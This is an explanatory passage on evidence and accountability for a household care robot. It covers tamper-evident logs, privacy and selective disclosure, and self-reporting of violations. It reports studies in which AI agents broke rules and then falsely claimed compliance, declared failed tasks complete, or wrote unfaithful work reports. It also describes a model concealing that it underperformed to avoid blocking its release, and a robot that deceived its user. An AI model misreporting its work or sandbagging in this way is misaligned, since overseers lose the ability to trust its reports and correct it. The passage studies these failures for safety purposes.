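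Both records are "exclusively" for showing a national authority that the machine conforms to Annex III, and the authority must give reasons for requesting them. According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a sales page for standards, the draft European standard prEN 50742 covers the log of software versions, so makers should get more detailed guidance on that log.

These clauses don't give the grandmother a right to see any of the records. An authority can examine them to check whether the robot conforms, but the stated purposes don't include helping her win compensation. She may be able to get the data through a court, or by asking for the personal data the company holds about her, but that right would have to come from another law.

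The record may also lack what she needs. The maker may escape the one-year duty by arguing, as it could to avoid an independent assessment, that the check on hot drinks is a convenience or that a frozen model isn't self-evolving. Neither clause expressly requires the robot to record the camera image or the arm's movement. Even if the robot recorded the right data, the maker could delete them after a year, possibly before she had found a lawyer.

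A recorder built to the draft standard could lose the data sooner, because it overwrites its oldest records when full, so the maker needs separate storage for anything the law protects. A family that wants more than the law provides should write that into the purchase contract, for example as a promise to preserve the full record and hand over a copy within seven days of an injury.

### A chain of three events

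The maker, the owner and an intruder may all have a reason to change the record. A checksum won't stop them, because anyone who edits an entry can calculate a new checksum for it. Winfield and colleagues specify only a non-cryptographic checksum, so their draft protects the record against faults but not deliberate changes.

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry gets a fingerprint calculated from its own content and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

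**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)**

Here *eᵢ* is the new entry, *hᵢ₋₁* the previous fingerprint and *H* the hash function. The toy hash from the attestation example can show the effect. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. In this example, each entry is just the tea's temperature in °C, to keep the sums short.

| Event | Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
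|---|---|---|---|
| The robot pours the tea | 92 | 7 × 0 + 92 = 92 | 92 |
| The robot hands her the cup | 70 | 7 × 92 + 70 = 714 | 14 |
| The robot puts the cup on the table | 61 | 7 × 14 + 61 = 159 | 59 |

Somebody now changes the 70 to 49, just under the limit of 50 °C. An investigator recalculates the handover's fingerprint and gets 7 × 92 + 49 = 693, so 93, but the log has 14. If the editor had also replaced the 14 with 93, the mismatch would move to the next entry, where 7 × 93 + 61 = 712 gives 12 and the log has 59. To hide the change, the editor has to recalculate the handover's fingerprint and every later one.

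A computer can do that in moments, even for three million entries. The edited log then ends in 12 and is internally consistent. The investigator can expose the edit only if somebody else recorded the original final fingerprint, 59, where the editor couldn't reach it.

*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) uses a chain of this kind to record what a robot's software treats as true about its surroundings, for example that a cup is on the table. Each entry has a serial number, a confidence value and a reference to its source. The software converts every entry to a fixed format before hashing it, because even an extra space would change the fingerprint.

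Li tested the chain on logs from 103 simulated runs of a Unitree G1 humanoid. In separate trials, Li altered one entry in each log, deleted one from the middle, swapped two neighbouring entries and duplicated one. The chain exposed all 412 changes. The checker for an ordinary log detected none, but it tested only whether the file was readable, so the comparison is little evidence of how well other protected logs would do.

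The chain increased storage by only 1.72%. Writing was much slower because the program rechecked the whole log before adding each entry. Adding 500 entries took 52 seconds, so a robot that produces 100 entries a second could not use this version. Li suggests remedies such as checking and writing entries in batches.

### What a chain misses, and what fills the gaps

If the editor deletes the last two entries instead of changing one, the log contains a single event, the robot pouring tea, with the correct fingerprint 92. A reader can't tell from the log that a handover ever happened.

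Bindschaedler and colleagues measured this weakness by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but not at the last entry, which has no successor. A robot's last entry may well be the most important, because people tend to switch a robot off after it hurts somebody.

The editor can also replace the whole log, or prepare one version for the family and another for the regulator. Each version would have a valid chain. Finally, the robot may never have recorded the handover at all. Different measures deal with these problems:

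| Problem | Measure | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider replaces the log | The recorder signs its fingerprints | Whoever controls the key can sign a new log |
| The key holder replaces the log | Someone outside keeps earlier fingerprints | Changing entries made since the last one sent |
| Someone deletes the end of the log | Someone outside keeps earlier fingerprints | Deleting entries made since the last one sent |
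| Different people receive different versions | Independent witnesses compare fingerprints | All the witnesses colluding |
| The robot never records the event | None of the above | Any omission |

Signing requires a private key, so it matters where that key is kept. In White and colleagues' Black Block Recorder, the recording program runs in a protected area of the processor and has its own key, separate from the robot's. Each fingerprint needs both signatures before it leaves the robot, so stealing one key isn't enough to add false fingerprints. But if the maker controls both keys, signatures alone don't prevent it from rewriting the log.

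Anchoring means sending fingerprints to somebody outside the maker's control. White and colleagues anchor to a blockchain, a shared ledger that several parties maintain and that none of them can rewrite without the others noticing. *Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain and ROS 2 Integration for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2022) counts their system among the early uses of blockchains for this purpose in robotics. On a computer, the recorder lost about as many messages as the standard software, so the hashing added little overhead. The network traffic was more of a burden. Sending one fingerprint per second for each of 20 data streams took about 110 kilobits a second, or 1.2 GB a day. Most of that was signatures and packaging, since a fingerprint with its serial number takes only 36 bytes.

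Agent Flight Recorder cuts the traffic by bundling events. It hashes the events in a bundle in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. To prove that an event belongs to a bundle of 100, the recorder's owner needs to show only the event's record and seven fingerprints, one from each level below the root. The system combines each root with the one before it and anchors the resulting 32 bytes.

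Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of 48 microseconds and storage of 512 bytes per event. Nearly all the events were synthetic, and none came from a robot. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events, in bundles of 100, costs $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. For a robot that records one event per second, anchoring on the cheaper network would cost about $720 a year, and an intruder could still alter up to the last 100 seconds of the record. Bundles of 1,000 would reduce the cost to about $72 a year, but an intruder could then alter up to the last 17 minutes.

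Even $72 is more than most families need to spend. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a public blockchain justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral party, but a family and a maker can agree on one in the purchase contract. The robot could send a 32-byte fingerprint of its log to the family's insurer every minute, which would add up to 46 kilobytes a day, not counting message overhead. It could also send one immediately after a protective stop or a violation, so that the newest entries aren't left unprotected until the next scheduled fingerprint.

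A single outside party might lose the fingerprints or side with the maker. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, therefore want everyone who might be in a dispute to hold the same root, including the machine's vendor, the supplier of its algorithms, the operator, the insurer and the regulator. In the case of the flat, it might be enough to keep copies with the maker, with the insurer and on the granddaughter's phone. If the maker later presents a different history, that history's root won't match the one on her phone.

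### An unaltered record can still be incomplete

A chain with signatures, anchors and witnesses can prove that nobody has changed an entry since a certain time, but not that the entry was true or that the robot recorded everything. If a thermometer is faulty, the log will preserve its wrong readings. An intruder who takes control of the recorder can also write false entries from then on, with valid fingerprints and signatures.

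Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say they don't aim for a complete record. If an action bypasses the recorder, their system never registers it. This can happen even when the maker is honest. An engineer may add a remote-control mode for repairs and forget to connect it to the recorder, or the robot may lose power before it saves the last half-second of data.

Audita can reveal some omissions, because each message has to cite the messages it acts on. Suppose the planner orders a handover and the arm controller carries it out. The controller signs a message that includes the fingerprint of the planner's order. If somebody deletes the order, the fingerprint matches no message in the record, and the auditor marks the order as missing.

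Du and Chen's software then reports each party's responsibility as a range instead of a single value. Missing messages can widen the range, so destroying evidence makes the result visibly less certain instead of clearly absolving anyone. Missing messages can't raise the lower limit for a party whose own messages all pass the checks.

Their guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Investigators can run the same software again and get exactly the same result.
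- The parties influence one another only through recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

The assumption about recorded messages seems the hardest to satisfy in a home. The grandmother may nudge the cup, or the boy may shout and make her turn around, and neither event is a message between parts of the robot. The citations also don't help if the planner's order and everything that cites it are missing.

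Engineers can make omissions harder to hide. The recorder can read motor commands and sensor signals directly, so that the planner doesn't control what gets recorded. It can also write an entry at fixed intervals, even when the robot is idle. If it normally writes every two seconds and the log jumps from 15:02:10 to 15:04:40, an investigator can tell that two and a half minutes are missing, but not what happened during them. A separate counter in the motor controller could show that the arm moved in that time.

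Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest using remote attestation to show that every command passes through an unmodified recorder. They leave this to future work, and it would not cover anything outside the attested software. A maker can honestly promise only to state which events the recorder covers, trigger those events on purpose, and publish how many reached the log.

### Filming the people the robot protects

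A recorder in a care robot may film a grandmother in the bath, her grandchildren in their pyjamas, and a nurse who never agreed to be filmed. White and colleagues require the consent of the robot's owner, but the owner can't consent for every visitor. Families who dislike being filmed may cover the cameras, which would make the robot more dangerous.

The robot can use less storage by saving video only around certain events. It keeps the last 30 seconds in temporary memory and continually overwrites them. If a protective stop, a high contact force or a monitor's verdict triggers the recorder, it saves those 30 seconds and the next 30. With the two cameras from the storage estimate, each trigger produces 60 MB of video, so five triggers a day would produce 300 MB, compared with 86 GB for continuous recording.

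This works well for collisions, which the sensors detect at once, but badly when the robot gives the grandmother the wrong tablet. It puts the tablet gently into her hand, no sensor registers anything unusual, and she feels ill two hours later, long after the images have been erased. The triggers also tend to have the same gaps as the harm rule, because if the maker never thought of a danger when writing the rule, it probably didn't think of a trigger for it.

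Encryption lets the robot keep its full record while limiting who can view it. The main difficulty is deciding who holds the key. If the maker has it, the company can watch recordings from the flat whenever it likes. If only the grandmother has it, she may lose it, or refuse to hand it over when the robot has hurt a visitor. The key can be divided among three people, such as the grandmother, the maker and an independent investigator, so that any two of them can unlock the record together.

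Even with encryption, Agent Flight Recorder leaves the time of each event and the name of the tool readable, which in a home could reveal when somebody gets up at night. A fingerprint can also reveal a short entry. If an entry contains only a whole-number temperature from 0 to 100 °C, anyone with its fingerprint can hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches. White and colleagues start each log with a random number so that similar logs don't produce the same fingerprints. But that number goes directly into only the first fingerprint. Each later one is computed from its own entry and the fingerprint before it, so anyone who has two consecutive fingerprints can still try every possible value of a short entry. Adding a new, secret random number to each entry would prevent this.

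An investigator who needs one minute of video shouldn't get a whole month. Bindschaedler and colleagues solve this by giving each event its own key. Their software derives a key for each bundle from a master secret, and then a key for each event from the bundle's key:

**bundle key = KDF(master secret, bundle number)**

**event key = KDF(bundle key, event number)**

A key derivation function (KDF) is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so the owner can give an investigator the keys for three events out of a thousand and she can't work out the other keys. She decrypts each of the three events, calculates its fingerprint and checks that it matches the anchored record.

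This arrangement, called selective disclosure, protects the family only while the investigation is cooperative. Anyone who obtains a bundle's key, for instance through a court order, can read every event in that bundle. Selective disclosure also lets whoever holds the keys disclose only the flattering events. The serial numbers help investigators notice omissions: if the maker discloses events 4,211 and 4,213, the investigator knows that 4,212 exists and can ask for it.

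The family may also want the maker to delete a recording, but removing it from the chain would look like tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the content outside the chain, so the maker can destroy the key and leave the fingerprint in place. Destroying the event's key isn't enough, because the maker could derive it again from the bundle's key. In this design, the maker could also derive the bundle's key from the master secret, so it would have to destroy the master secret as well or encrypt the recording again with an unrelated key. Whether any of this satisfies data protection law depends on the country and on what the remaining data reveal.

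For the flat, it seems best to keep the robot's decisions, commands and sensor readings for a year, and three days of encrypted video, which takes about 260 GB. Three days would give the grandmother time to connect the tablet with feeling ill. If somebody reports an injury or the recorder detects a violation, the robot would preserve the surrounding video until the investigation ends. The video would stay in the flat, and only the fingerprints would go to the insurer and the granddaughter's phone.

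## Having the robot report its own violations

The granddaughter will glance at a message on her phone or ask the robot how the afternoon went, rather than decrypt three days of video every time she visits. The message and the robot's answer are both self-reports, but different software produces them, and they fail in different ways.

### A fixed message and a composed account

The message on her phone can come from a runtime monitor. An engineer writes the message in advance, with gaps for the time and temperature. When the monitor detects a violation, it fills the gaps and sends the message. The model that planned the handover doesn't write or send the message, so it can't withhold it or make the violation sound harmless. But the monitor checks only rules that someone has turned into a formula, so it would have sent nothing about the sleeping powder in Wednesday's tea.

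A language model composes the robot's answer to her question, usually the same model that planned the robot's actions. The model can mention the sleeping powder and answer follow-up questions, but it can also write "I put the cup on the table" just as fluently when the robot did something else.

An app should display the monitor's message separately from the model's account. If the model is allowed to rephrase the monitor's message in a friendlier tone, it could turn "70 °C in a person's hands" into "the tea was a little warm", and the granddaughter would lose the only part of the report that didn't depend on the model.

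A report is usable if she, or an investigator, can act on it without asking the robot anything else. For that it needs six parts:

| Part | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Hot drinks go on the table, never into her hands | Monitor |
| Time | 15:02:10 to 15:02:14 | Monitor |
| Evidence | Thermometer at 70 °C, log entries 4,211 to 4,213 | Recorder |
| Severity | No injury seen, but a scald was possible | Model, then a person |
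| Action taken | The robot took the cup back and put it on the table | Motor and camera records |
| Uncertainty | Steam covered the lens, so she may have held the cup for longer | Monitor and model |

The robot's report should give two severity values, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that could have occurred. If it gave only the first, every near miss would count as harmless. The report should also cite specific log entries as evidence, because a general assurance that the robot checked its sensors gives nobody anything to look up.

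### Five places where a report can fail

Suppose the robot hands the grandmother a cup at 70 °C. A true report reaches the granddaughter only if five things go right.

| Failure | What happens with the tea | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensed | The thermometer shows 48 °C | A second sensor |
| Not recognised as a violation | The software thinks the cup is on the table | A separate check that may answer "undecided" |
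| Not recorded | The robot loses power before it saves the entry | A recorder with its own battery |
| Not reported | The model's summary leaves the handover out | An automatic fixed message |
| Reported misleadingly | "I made sure her tea was safe to drink" | Comparison with the record |

A robot that doesn't sense a hazard can honestly report that nothing happened. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) treats reporting as the last of four tasks, after identifying hazards, assessing risks and reducing them. In the paper's experiments, NASA's humanoid Valkyrie responded properly to the risk in three of five trials of a household task. The errors in the other two occurred because the lighting changed how colours looked to the hazard detector. Whenever the detector worked, the robot dealt with the hazard. Five trials are too few to show how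 often such errors happen, but training the robot to be honest would not have prevented these two.

Recognition fails when the software has the evidence but misjudges it. *FailBench* (2026) examines how vision-language models judge whether a robot has succeeded at a task. The models usually detected when the robot had picked the wrong object, but usually missed physical failures, such as a slipping grasp, a gripper that closed on nothing, or an object released in the wrong place. Gemma 4 31B, whose written reasoning the researchers could read, often stated what it was unsure about but still scored the attempt as a success. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

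If a model like this judged the handover, it would probably answer "no violation" when uncertain. The maker should let it answer "undecided" and have the robot report those cases too.

If each of the five steps works 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones worked, the granddaughter gets a true report of about 77% of violations (0.95⁵). A maker that advertises reports as 95% accurate may have measured only the last step. To find a weak step, a tester can stage violations with a dummy in the armchair and trace each one from the sensor to the phone.

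### What software agents write about their own work

Most of the evidence on composed accounts comes from software agents. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models as agents in simulated organisations. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment without a second signature. In some runs, the software also prompted the agent to continue until the work was done, and prompted it to resume if it stopped early.

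The agents had usually been shown the rule before they broke it. When the rule was in an internal document and the agent was under orders to keep going, 98.3% of violations came after the agent had been shown the rule's text. In 89% of a judged sample, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Sensing errors therefore can't explain these failures, and ignorance of the rule rarely can.

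Lee and colleagues had another model sort the final reports that followed 178 violations into five types. The totals in the table are the sums of their results for each model.

| Final report after a violation | All 12 models | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the agent kept the rule | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Describes the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 7 | 1 |
| Admits the violation and justifies it | 43 | 1 | 8 |
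| Admits the violation | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves the violation out | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 178 | 20 | 10 |

Only 38% of the reports admitted the violation, and a third claimed compliance. Few simply left the action out. Others described it without calling it a violation. In the flat, an example would be "I topped up her tea while she was holding the cup." That is true, and an investigator could use it, but a granddaughter who doesn't know the rule wouldn't realise that it describes a violation.

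The worst reports contradicted the facts. One agent published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then listed the update as a draft waiting for approval.

The differences between models are large but uncertain. Muse Glimmer 30B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 19 reports, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made no false claims in five reports and Qwen 3.8 27B made none in ten. A model that made false claims a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of producing ten reports without one. The 178 violations are also not a random sample, because they come from tasks on which the agent broke the rule only when told to keep going. The most worrying pattern is that the six models with the most violations admitted them least often, in at most 9 of about 20 reports each, so a maker that relied on self-reports would miss many violations by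 the robots it most needs to check.

Unfaithful reports are also common in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared each claim in 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agent had done before writing it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

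To find out what kinds of claims these were, Yang and colleagues also collected cases in which an agent admitted an error after a user challenged its claim. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Most of the rest misreported an observation, credited evidence to the wrong thing, or gave a faulty technical explanation. In one case, an agent reported that a new version of a program was running and healthy, but the healthy version was the old one. A robot would make the same mistake if it cited the previous cup's temperature for the current one. Because the collection contains only errors that users noticed, it probably underrepresents subtler ones.

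Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector by giving GPT-6 Astra a list of things to check. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Without the list, when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, the same model found 59.7%. Specific questions evidently help, but the detector also needs a full record of the work.

A report can also mislead by being short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,115 programming sessions that had both a final report and a log of actions. The reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims about them. Another model, given only the report, reconstructed about a fifth of the log.

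No reader wants all 59 actions, so brevity isn't a fault in itself. The trouble is that the agent chooses which tenth to mention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports resemble what the agent did or what it had planned to do, using a measure that amounts to this:

**drift = share of the report that fits the plan − share that fits the log**

Suppose the robot plans to fetch a cup, pour the tea, wait and put the cup on the table. It actually fetches the cup, pours the tea and hands over the cup. It then reports that it fetched the cup, poured the tea and put the cup on the table. All three reported steps appear in the plan in the same order, but only two appear in the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

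On average, the reports leaned only slightly towards the plan, but they leaned further the more the agents departed from it (correlation 0.55). The measure is coarse because it sorts actions into six types. Still, a violation is often a departure from the plan, so this lean would make a robot's report least reliable when the family most needs it.

### What carries over to robots

People now use the same models to control robots. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex operated simulated robot arms in 30 tasks. When a task had failed, Claude Code still declared it complete in 82.1% of cases and Codex in 70.9%. On a real arm, Claude Code wrote a program that placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, then wrongly declared the task complete.

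The agent often already had the evidence it needed to see that its claim was false. Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge only the last images the agent had received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, although the judge for Codex was the same model that had made the claims. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again. In a separate comparison, telling the agent which individual grasps and placements had failed only lowered the share of failures it declared complete from 87.5% to 81.2%. A household robot would do better to take a new picture before reporting and have a fresh copy of the model judge it.

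In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in simulated homes, where each run had to end with a report that the software checked against the true state of the home. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each left the home in the required state in about 40% of runs, but Doubao also reported this correctly in 37.1% of all runs and InternVL in only 17.4%. InternVL mostly failed by never sending a report, whereas GPT-5.4 tended to send false ones. In the simplest reporting task, saying whether something was on or off, or open or closed, GPT-5.4 gave a correct final report in 72.0% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90.4%. Both models have newer successors, so these rates are probably out of date. *From Language to Action* (2026) also notes that models controlling a simulated robot can misjudge a failure as a success.

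These robot tests measured claims about finished tasks, so they don't show how often a robot would deny breaking a harm rule. The percentages from office work don't apply to robots either. A software agent's log entry for a payment is almost the same thing as the payment, but a robot's log of opening its gripper doesn't show whether the grandmother had hold of the cup. Robots will therefore probably make more honest mistakes in their reports than software agents, in addition to any false assurances their models have learned to give.

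### Punishing reports teaches silence

Training can make a model conceal violations even if the model doesn't intend anything. Suppose the model gets 1 point for each drink served and loses 5 points for each violation the trainers know about, and the trainers discover 20% of the violations it doesn't report. If the model commits a violation while serving a drink, it scores 1 − 5 = −4 points if it reports the violation and an average of 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0 points if it doesn't. Training reinforces whichever behavior scores higher, so the model learns not to report violations.

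With *P* for the penalty and *d* for the chance of discovery, a report costs *P* and silence costs *dP* on average. Silence is cheaper unless the trainers discover everything. They can add a penalty *C* for concealment, but honesty then pays only if

**d(P + C) > P, so C > P(1 − d) / d**

In the example, *C* has to be more than 20 points, four times the penalty for the violation itself. If the trainers discovered only 2% of unreported violations, *C* would have to be more than 245. A penalty that large could lead the model to report every cup of tea as a possible violation, just to avoid the penalty.

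OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the penalty for reporting a violation. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

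Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a percentage of all cases, not just those with a violation. The model would have concealed about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

One experiment makes the separation look promising. The researchers asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words, and scored it with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required numbers after its sentences, whatever their true length, and fooled the judge more and more often. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure.

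Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time. Training then favours the trick. A lie in the confession may also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, the model gets more reward for confessing than for lying.

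The argument works best when the model can identify what it did wrong and point to the evidence. It is weaker for a report that nothing went wrong, since checking such a report can be as hard as checking the original work. In the flat, the judge might see only the robot's log. If the log doesn't show that the grandmother held the cup, the judge will accept a false "all clear" and see no basis for a true confession. Training on such cases could teach the robot not to confess, so the maker should first make sure the log covers the events the robot is supposed to report.

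Most of the violations that the model failed to confess happened when it was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its mistake. In a later version, Barak and colleagues found that training mainly made the model more likely to state outright that it had failed, when it would previously have said it was unsure. On one test the confessions seemed to get worse. The model admitted giving wrong answers, but often didn't say that it had done so to stay below a score that would have prevented its release. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly about everything on the list and never mention a problem that nobody asked about. A family with a short list of harm rules could ask the robot about each one and still not hear about a danger that the rules don't cover.

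Other researchers keep honest reporting more separate from the model that acts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporting behaviour in a small add-on to the network. The add-on is switched off while the model works, so training it can't change how the model does its job. The same paper describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit simple factual mistakes also became more likely to admit hidden goals.

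Training a model to obey a rule can make its reports worse. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes models that learned to leave certain ingredients out of recipes. Two training methods produced fully compliant recipes in 93.7% and 96% of cases on an ordinary prompt, but the models became worse at reporting the restriction. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) also finds, though only in a controlled setting, that whether models disclose their failures is unstable under reinforcement learning. None of these experiments involved a robot in a home. Makers should still retest a robot's reports after every round of safety training, even if the robot now breaks fewer rules.

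### What aviation does with confessions

The people who build and use the robot have the same incentive to underreport as the model. If a maker judges its engineers by the number of reported violations, the easiest way to lower that number is to raise the reporting threshold. If a care home disciplines staff whenever a robot reports a near miss, someone will learn how to clear the report.

Aviation in the United States has dealt with this problem since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report near misses and mistakes. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for anyone who reported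 the violation within ten days and meets certain other conditions. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

A similar scheme for service robots could protect reports of near misses and of violations in which nobody was hurt, while injuries would still go to an investigator. The body that collects the reports should be independent of both the maker and the regulator, just as NASA is independent of the airlines and the FAA. If one maker discovered a problem, such as steam on a lens, this body could warn all the others. The grandmother would keep her right to compensation for a scald.

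Unlike a pilot, who decides whether to file a report, a robot can send a fixed message every time. Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet. A scheme for robots could measure this better if the monitors sent their messages automatically and people or models added the context.

The maker can still train the robot to break fewer rules, but it should base the penalties on what an independent monitor detects and keep them the same whether or not the robot reports the violation. The robot's own reports are better used to repair sensors, correct rules and decide what to test next. Choosing the software version with the fewest self-reported violations brings back the incentive not to report them.

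### Asking "why did you do that?"

When a robot reports a violation, people usually ask why it happened. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *The "Why Did You Do That?" Button*, built a system that answers such questions for programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The system keeps a trace of these while the program runs. When somebody asks about an action, it searches backwards through the trace for the plan that produced the action and the beliefs and events that led to that plan. It then translates the result into everyday language using a dictionary written for the particular robot.

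If the granddaughter asked such a robot why it had handed over the tea, it might answer, "I had the goal of serving tea. I believed the tea was cool. My plan for cool tea is to hand it over." The belief was false because the thermometer was faulty, but the explanation correctly describes why the robot acted, and she can use it to find the fault. The robot would also give the same explanation if she asked again the next day.

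A learned planner has no such list of beliefs and plans to search. A language model can still give a reason, but it composes that reason after the event. It may give the plausible explanation that it handed over the tea because the grandmother seemed thirsty, even if her thirst had no influence on the decision. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research in which a model's stated reasoning differed from the process that produced its answer.

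Composed reasons may still have some value. *Split Personality Training* cites evidence that models have some access to their own internal states. Barak and colleagues note that when a model confesses, it can draw on the internal processing behind its original answer, including parts it never put into words. They don't yet know how much this improves the confession.

An engineer can test a composed reason by changing the thing it mentions. If the robot reports that it put the cup on the table because the tea was hot, the engineer can run the same software on the same scene with cool tea. The explanation gains support if the robot now hands over the cup, but if it still puts the cup on the table, the heat didn't decide its action. The maker can also combine logged and composed reasons, using logged reasons for the hand-written rules and labelling everything else as the model's own interpretation.

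A robot that admits deceiving people may regain less of their trust than one that apologises without admitting it. *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) describes a simulation in which people drove a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant falsely warned them of police ahead and advised them to drive slowly. Afterwards it gave one of several responses, and none of the apologies fully restored people's trust. A bare "I'm sorry" worked better than the apologies that admitted the deception, perhaps because people took the false warning for a malfunction. Among the apologies that admitted the lie, the one that explained the reason worked best. A maker that tunes its robot to keep customers' trust could therefore end up with one that apologises without admitting what it did.

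People also judge some kinds of deception more harshly than others. In *Human Perceptions of Social Robot Deception Behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) asked almost 500 people about three invented robots. Participants were most tolerant of a care robot that hid her husband's death from a woman with Alzheimer's disease, and they disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed people in a home. The study didn't include a robot that lied about breaking a safety rule, but such a lie resembles the secret filming because both hide what the robot is doing from the people who live with it. The granddaughter might forgive the robot for telling her grandmother a comforting story, but she would still want it to send her the tea's correct temperature.

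## Checking the robot's report against the evidence after an incident

Suppose the robot phones the granddaughter, who arrives to find her grandmother on the kitchen floor with a scalded hand. The robot has also sent an account: "She asked for tea. I served it at 48 °C and put the cup on the table. When she fell, I called you within a minute." An investigator has to find out how much of this is true, and some of the evidence may disappear before the investigator arrives.

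### Securing the scene and the record

The grandmother needs first aid before anyone investigates what happened. Somebody then triggers the robot's protective stop, or has it sit down well away from her. Cutting the power instead could make a two-legged robot fall on her and could erase any data the recorder hasn't saved. The cup and the spilled tea should stay where they are until somebody has photographed them.

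The robot's record comes next. A restart can clear temporary memory, an update can replace the planner that made the decision, and a robot that carries on working overwrites its oldest video. The investigator therefore works in this order:

1. She photographs the robot's clock next to a phone that shows network time.
2. She lets the robot send its latest log fingerprint to the insurer, then disconnects it from the network so that no update or remote command can reach it.
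3. She copies the whole record and calculates a fingerprint of the copy.
4. She notes the versions of the model, constitution and prompts, and asks the maker in writing to keep those versions along with any remote-control records on its own servers.

No one should question the robot before then, because each question adds entries to the log and a language model may give a different account each time. The first account is the most useful because the robot sent it before anyone could influence what it reported.

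She also needs evidence that did not come from the robot. This might include data from a fall sensor in the floor, the phone company's call record, a neighbour who heard a cry, and the burn itself. Witnesses should give their statements separately, before they hear the robot's version, because people easily adjust their memories to what others tell them. A doctor can judge whether the burn fits the story. Water at 48 °C typically takes minutes to burn an adult's skin, so a deep scald from a brief spill suggests that the tea was hotter. To check this, the investigator tests the robot's thermometer against another one before anybody cleans the robot.

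### False agreement

The investigator now puts everything on one timeline. Suppose the floor sensor registered the fall at 15:04:00 and the robot's log has the call at 15:04:40. The photograph shows that the robot's clock was 95 seconds slow, so the call really went out at 15:06:15, which matches the phone company's record. That was 135 seconds after the fall, so the robot broke its 60-second rule. Without the clock correction, the sensor and the log would have seemed to show that the robot called within the limit.

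The photograph has to come first because many devices reset their clocks when they reconnect to a network, which makes the error hard to reconstruct. An event that appears in two records also helps. If somebody knocked the table, the sound in a phone video and the jolt in the robot's joint readings mark the same moment. Some error always remains. If the investigator knows the clock difference only to within five seconds, and the records show the robot letting go of the cup and the grandmother taking hold of it three seconds apart, she can't tell which happened first.

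Shared sensors also cause false agreement. The robot's log, the monitor's message, the app and the robot's account all give the tea's temperature as 48 °C, but all four readings come from one thermometer. If that thermometer is wrong 2% of the time, so are all four records. Three such thermometers with independent errors would all be wrong at once only 0.0008% of the time. The investigator should therefore trace each record to the sensor and program that produced it, and count records with the same origin once. Records from a smart-home hub need particular care, because the hub may list "person in armchair" as its own observation when it got this from the robot's camera.

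### One claim at a time

The robot's account has only three sentences, but it makes at least five claims. Each needs its own verdict.

| Claim | Evidence the reporting software did not write | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She asked for tea | She remembers asking | Confirmed |
| The tea was at 48 °C | A deep scald, and a thermometer that reads 20 degrees low in a test | Contradicted |
| The robot put the cup on the table | None, because steam covered its camera and she doesn't remember | Uncheckable |
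| It called the granddaughter | The phone company's record | Confirmed |
| It called within a minute of the fall | The floor sensor and the phone record, 135 seconds apart | Contradicted |

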